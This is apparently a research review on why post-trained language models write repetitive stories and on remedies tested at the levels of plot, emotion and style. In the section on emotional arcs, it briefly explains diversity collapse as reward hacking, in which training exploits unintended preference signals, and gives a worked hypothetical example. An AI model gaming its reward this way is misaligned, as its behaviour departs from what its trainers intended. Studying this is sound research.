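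Researchers should tune each competing method equally and report every setting they tried. They should also decide beforehand how much quality loss they would accept. If readers split evenly between two methods over 60 comparisons, the true preference for either could still be anywhere from about 37% to 63%, so quality could have declined even if the test finds "no significant difference". With 1,000 comparisons, the range narrows to about 47% to 53%.

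A judge could then extend the test to more prompts, as long as it wasn't used in training or to choose the drafts. Researchers would first check whether it agrees with the readers on the most unusual stories, because a judge that agrees with them only on familiar stories can't show that a more varied model kept its quality.

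## Does the variety reach plot, emotion and style?

Most researchers test their remedies with word counts or embedding distances, but both can rise while the stories keep the same plot. The few deeper tests have mixed results. Some remedies vary plots a little, but one study found that variety in the stories' emotional course collapsed even under training meant to preserve variety.

### Six levels of variation

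Two stories can differ at one level and match at the next:

| Level | Two stories that differ here | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Words | A keeper saves a drowning sailor; a lighthouse man rescues a sinking seaman | Meaning |
| Meaning | A keeper saves a sailor from the sea; a ranger saves a hiker from a fire | Features: both are somber adventures in the third person |
| Story features | The ranger's rescue as somber realism and as comic science fiction | Plot: someone ignores a warning, gets trapped and is saved |
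| Plot structure | A hiker gets trapped and is saved; a baker loses her shop and wins it back | Emotional course: things get worse, then better |
| Emotional course | The baker wins her shop back; the baker loses it for good | Style: long, lyrical sentences |
| Style | The baker's defeat in lyrical description and in bare dialogue | Everything but the words |

Plot, emotion and style overlap, since a new ending changes both the plot and the emotional course. An embedding reflects several of them at once, so a larger distance between two stories' embeddings doesn't show which one changed.

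Emotional course, or emotional arc, is the rise and fall of feeling through a story. Elkins's *The Shapes of Stories* describes research led by Andrew Reagan suggesting that six basic shapes dominate fiction: a rise, a fall, and the four patterns that add one or two reversals.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures two of the deeper levels with numbers. It compares where the turning points fall in each story and how arousal, the intensity of feeling, changes from sentence to sentence. Both measures can miss large differences, because a wedding halfway through one story and a murder halfway through another count as turning points in the same place, and joy can be as intense as terror. *RISE-RL* (2026) instead uses a judge to compare two sets of texts on organization, viewpoint, tone and imagery, each considered separately. Under its rules, changing "I" to "she" counts as a new viewpoint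 only if it changes the reader's experience.

### The same events in different words

Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the start of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman for directions. Kafka's policeman tells him to give up and turns away. In 50 of GPT-4's 100 continuations, the policeman sends the man down the second street on the left, and in 18, down the second on the right. In 16, a bakery is a landmark. The sentences differ, so a count of repeated word sequences would miss most of this repetition.

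To measure such repetition, the researchers divide a story into segments. They cut it off after segment $j$, have a model write many continuations, and ask GPT-4 how many contain an event like the one in a later segment $i$. That fraction is $p_{i,j}$. The segment's score is a weighted average over all the earlier cuts:

$$SG_i = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j\log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j}.$$

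The constant $\lambda$ is below 1, so the shortest openings count most. Suppose a rescue in the third segment reappears in 10% of the continuations written from the first segment alone and in 50% of those written from the first two. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its score is (0.5 × 2.30 + 0.25 × 0.69)/0.75, or about 1.8, and an event that reappeared in fewer continuations would score higher.

In a test on 100 stories, events written by GPT-4 and Llama 3 often reappeared in other model-written continuations, while events from human stories rarely did. Scores based on this repetition correlated moderately with how surprising people found each segment. But the method compares human stories only with a model's continuations, so it can't measure how often human writers repeat one another.

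D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, collected human stories for 44 prompts from Reddit and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. In each test, an annotator read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story came from a model, annotators chose a different model's story over a human one 91% of the time. Even when the first story was human, they chose a model's story over another human one in 73% of cases, though that figure rests on only 11 comparisons.

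An automatic version compared embeddings of each story's themes, actions and outcomes. For most of the larger models, a second story by the same model was the closer match 80 to 90% of the time. For human stories, a second human story was the closer match only 31% of the time.

D K and Hatzel also tested two simple ways to increase variety. First, they showed each model all the earlier stories in its group, including those by other models, and asked for a story as different from them as possible. The models' stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled human stories. Second, they varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0. This had a clear effect only on an OLMo model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

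These tests could miss a partial improvement because they record only which story is closer, not how close it is. If the models' stories became twice as different from one another but human stories were still further away, the choices would stay the same. The researchers also didn't try verbalized sampling or having a program make random choices. Verbalized sampling raised people's ratings of how much DeepSeek-R1's plots differed, so a better prompt can vary plots to some extent.

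### Narrative habits that survive editing

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) examined longer stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words. They took 10,272 human stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, then answered 304 questions about every story, such as whether it has subplots and how often it jumps in time.

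These are some of the differences:

| Feature | AI stories (%) | Human stories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77 | 52 |
| No subplots | 79 | 57 |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69 | 46 |
| Physical sensations convey emotion | 81 | 38 |

A classifier that used only narrative features, without the questions about style, could tell human from AI stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2 out of 100. This score balances missed cases against false alarms for each class.

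The researchers then had Gemini rewrite clichés, purple prose and similar flaws in 278 of its own stories. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. The edits left most of the narrative choices in place, and suppressing overused phrases would probably do the same. Antislop's training kept lexical diversity roughly flat, but its researchers did not measure plot.

Human stories were also moderately more varied in their narrative features, lying on average 22% further from their own center than the AI stories did from theirs. But the human stories came from many authors, and each model wrote only one story per prompt, so the figure is weak evidence of how much a model's stories vary when someone repeats a request.

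### Rhythm, emotion and style after ordinary training

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked emotion and style through post-training. They took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. They cut each story off at four points between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had four versions of OLMo 32B continue it: the base model and the models after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each version wrote five continuations, which the researchers compared with the author's ending.

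They measured three things:

- **Thematic movement:** how unevenly the subject shifts from one sentence to the next. They divide the standard deviation of the embedding distances between neighboring sentences by their mean. A story that lingers on one subject and then jumps to another scores higher than one that moves in equal steps.
- **Emotion:** the share of sentences that a classifier labels as conflict, surprise or curiosity, or neutral.
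- **Style:** how much the continuations vary on an embedding trained to respond to style rather than content.

These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

| Measure | Human | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of thematic movement | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Conflict (% of sentences) | 20 | 47 | 7.5 |
| Surprise or curiosity (%) | 21 | 33 | 13 |
| Neutral (%) | 29 | 13 | 45 |
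| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.52 |

On average, the final model's stories move slightly further from one sentence to the next than the human text does, but the steps are more alike. Only some emotions declined, with sadness and warmth staying fairly stable after supervised fine-tuning.

The first four rows describe what happens inside a story, so they don't measure output diversity. A model could write ten different plots, all at the same even pace. The five continuations of the same opening give the most relevant result for repeated requests. Their variation in style fell to 83% of the base model's level after supervised fine-tuning and to about 40% after DPO and reinforcement learning.

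The training may simply remove melodrama and smooth out erratic prose, as a good editor would. Li, Zhu and colleagues reject this reading for two reasons. The first is that the final model matches the emotion in human writing less closely than the base model did, but their own figures don't support that. The base model had 27 percentage points too much conflict, and the final model has 12.5 too little. For neutral sentences, both models are off by 16 points, in opposite directions.

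The second, better reason is that the final model departs most from the stories in *The New Yorker*, which professional editors shaped. In the human endings, conflict, surprise and curiosity made up about 41% of sentences in the magazine's stories, 27% in the workshop stories and 23% in the StoryStar stories. In the model's continuations, the share was about 20% for all three collections, which were within 3.3 points of one another. The differences in style between the collections almost disappeared as well.

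OLMo may be an extreme case. Instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 also wrote much less conflict, surprise and curiosity than their base models, but on *The New Yorker* they ended at 33 to 39%, not far below the human level. Their styles also narrowed less consistently than OLMo's. The researchers didn't ask readers whether the stories felt flat. They also tested only ordinary post-training, so their results show what a remedy would have to restore, but not whether any remedy restores it.

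### Emotional arcs under training meant to preserve variety

The other studies leave open whether the variety reaches plot, emotion and style. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper at ICML 2026, tracks the emotional arc and the type of opening in creative writing by models trained with techniques designed to preserve diversity. Variety in both still collapsed. The paper argues that earlier work judged such techniques by superficial measures, such as lexical diversity and embedding distance.

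This finding bears more directly on the remedies than the other evidence on this question does. A model can pass the usual tests and still begin every story the same way and take it through the same emotions. But the abstract names no techniques or models and gives no figures, so the result can't be attributed to DivPO, Darling or any other specific method, and it doesn't show how much worse ordinary training would have been.

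The paper's preliminary explanation is reward hacking. The preference data contain signals that nobody intended, and training exploits and amplifies them. An example shows how this could happen even when a method favors unusual drafts. Suppose half of a model's drafts end hopefully and the judge slightly prefers hopeful endings. As a result, 80% of the high-scoring drafts end hopefully, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. A method in the style of DivPO now picks a winner with rare words from the high-scoring drafts and a loser with common words from the low-scoring ones. If word choice is unrelated to the ending, the pairs look like this:

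| Winner's ending | Loser's ending | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | Not hopeful | 64 |
| Hopeful | Hopeful | 16 |
| Not hopeful | Not hopeful | 16 |
| Not hopeful | Hopeful | 4 |

Among the pairs whose endings differ, the one with the hopeful ending wins 16 times out of 17. The model learns to use rarer words and to end its stories hopefully. Darling's reward has a similar gap. Eight drafts with different plots can all earn the full diversity share even if they all end the same way.

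Preferences are probably only part of the cause. In *Narrative Flattening*, about half of the drop in thematic unevenness between the base model and the final one happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. So did most of the drop in stylistic variation between stories. The comparison is imperfect because the base model received only the story so far, while the tuned models also received an instruction. Still, Fortier and colleagues found that short answers, too, had already converged after supervised fine-tuning. Removing every hidden preference from the judge might therefore still leave a model that tends to repeat one emotional arc.

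### A remedy tested on plot

The most direct evidence that training can make plots more varied comes from CreativeInstruct, by Sahu and colleagues. They start with BACo, a routing method in which a base model and its tuned version write a text together. The base model supplies the next token when many are plausible, while the tuned model keeps the text coherent by supplying punctuation and the more predictable tokens.

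Sahu and colleagues generate 12,000 texts this way from 4,000 general writing prompts and put markers around the base model's passages. They then fine-tune the tuned model on the marked texts. The finished model inserts the markers itself and needs no second model while writing.

GPT-5 mini estimates their measure of plot, which is the smallest number of edits (GED) that would turn one story's graph of characters, places and events into another's, divided by the size of the larger graph:

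$$d(A,B) = \frac{\text{GED}(G_A, G_B)}{\max(|G_A|, |G_B|)}.$$

The paper's distance measure captures plot structure and little else. In the paper's examples, a story about a man who finds a body and runs away has a distance of 0 from the same story retold in synonyms. Having a guard lock a gate instead of closing it gives a distance of 0.10, and having a woman leave before breakfast instead of after it gives 0.45. Names and places become labels such as "Character1", so two versions of the same rescue, one at a lighthouse and one on a spaceship, should also have a distance of 0.

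These are average distances between stories for the same prompt:

| Model | Embedding distance, original | Embedding distance, CreativeInstruct | Plot distance, original | Plot distance, CreativeInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.309 | 0.458 | 0.366 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.290 | 0.395 | 0.442 | 0.523 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.250 | 0.295 | 0.416 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.399 | 0.369 | 0.453 | 0.498 |
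| Qwen3 32B | 0.253 | 0.301 | 0.466 | 0.478 |

Plot distance rose in all five models, by 49% for Llama but by less than 3% for Qwen3 32B. The paper's introduction gives Llama's structural gain as 63%, which matches the rise in Llama's Vendi score, not its plot distance. For Qwen3 8B, plot distance rose even though embedding distance fell.

Some of the added plot distance may come from less coherent stories. Judged coherence fell in all five models, with the largest drop, from 4.54 to 3.89 out of 5, in Qwen2.5 32B. But a separate reward model trained on human preferences in writing gave higher scores to four of the five models, so the new stories weren't simply worse.

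The plot measure needs a better test. Sahu and colleagues tested it on altered stories whose expected order they had set themselves. Its correlation with that order was 0.889, only slightly above the 0.852 of the better embedding measure. They didn't check it against readers' judgments of plot.

Three annotators compared sets of five very short stories from the original Llama model and from CreativeInstruct, for 50 prompts. They found CreativeInstruct's set more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%. The diversity result isn't significantly different from an even split.

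One of those prompts asks for a story about the only person who remembers yesterday. Four of the original model's five stories open with "I woke up to an eerie silence", and the fifth narrator wakes to an empty city. CreativeInstruct's openings vary more. One narrator asks a friend about yesterday's tornado, and another finds an old newspaper, though one story still begins with the eerie silence. Four of its five stories leave the narrator lonely, trapped or burdened. In these stories, the openings changed more than the emotional arc did.

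### What each remedy has been tested on

In this table, "targeted" means a method rewards variety at that level or builds it into the request, and "measured" means researchers tested variety at that level without targeting it. A dash means the main tests didn't examine that level separately.

| Remedy | Words or meaning | Story features | Plot structure | Emotional course | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
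| DivPO | Targeted | – | – | – | – |
| Chung and colleagues' weighting | Targeted | – | – | – | Targeted |
| Darling | Targeted | – | – | – | – |
| DPWriter | Targeted | – | Varied in plans, not measured | – | – |
| DivLM | Measured | Targeted | – | – | Targeted |
| Verbalized sampling | Measured | – | Rated by readers | – | – |
| Gacha Decoding | Measured | Targeted | – | – | – |
| Antislop | Targeted | – | – | – | Some sentence patterns |
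| QDAIF | – | Targeted | – | – | – |
| Tag-based training | Measured | Measured | – | – | – |
| CreativeInstruct | Measured | Names measured | Measured | – | – |

The column for emotional course is empty. DivLM's tones come closest to filling it, but Solati Dehkordi and Lampos assign one tone to a whole story, so a somber story with a hopeful end can get the same label as one with a tragic end. Their three styles (dialogue, action and description) are similarly broad.

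Chung and colleagues treat style more directly. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, one version of their method was for differences in content and another was for prose that seems to come from different authors. Combining the two worked best.

Stories can also become much more varied in features such as location and genre while their plots stay the same. Springer and colleagues' tag-based training closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity with the base model, but they measured diversity with one-word labels for such features, so the same rescue set in Baghdad and in Boston would have counted as different.

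Another method shows why plot, emotion and style need separate tests. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) collect answers from a base model, have its tuned version rewrite them, and use the results in preference training. This might preserve the base model's ideas but replace its style with the tuned model's. An embedding distance would combine any gain in the variety of ideas and any loss in the variety of style into one number.

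Researchers could run better tests by measuring turning points and arousal in stories from several remedies at once. Sahu and colleagues evaluated CreativeInstruct on story prompts from the Narrative Discourse dataset, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* uses that dataset's scheme for marking both features.

### When sameness is welcome

Repetition is sometimes acceptable, and surface variety can be worth as much as deeper variety. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which studies fiction requests in the WildChat collection, describes users who ask for story after story with similar themes and even the same characters. One user supplied the main events, including the purchase of a scarf and an attempt to prevent a forced marriage. The model could hardly change that plot without ignoring the request, so it could mostly vary only the wording, detail and style. For someone who reads dozens of such stories,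 fresh phrases and names are an improvement.

Conventions also help readers. People who choose a mystery usually want the crime solved, and people who choose a romance usually want the couple together at the end. If six emotional shapes cover most human fiction, a set of ten stories has to repeat some of them. A reward for unusual arcs could easily produce mysteries in which the crime is never solved.

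But conventions vary with the kind of story, and the habits described here appear across kinds. OLMo's endings for *The New Yorker* and for an open publishing site had nearly the same mix of emotions, although the human authors' mixes differed widely between the two. Convention also doesn't explain repeated details as specific as a policeman sending a lost man down the second street on the left.
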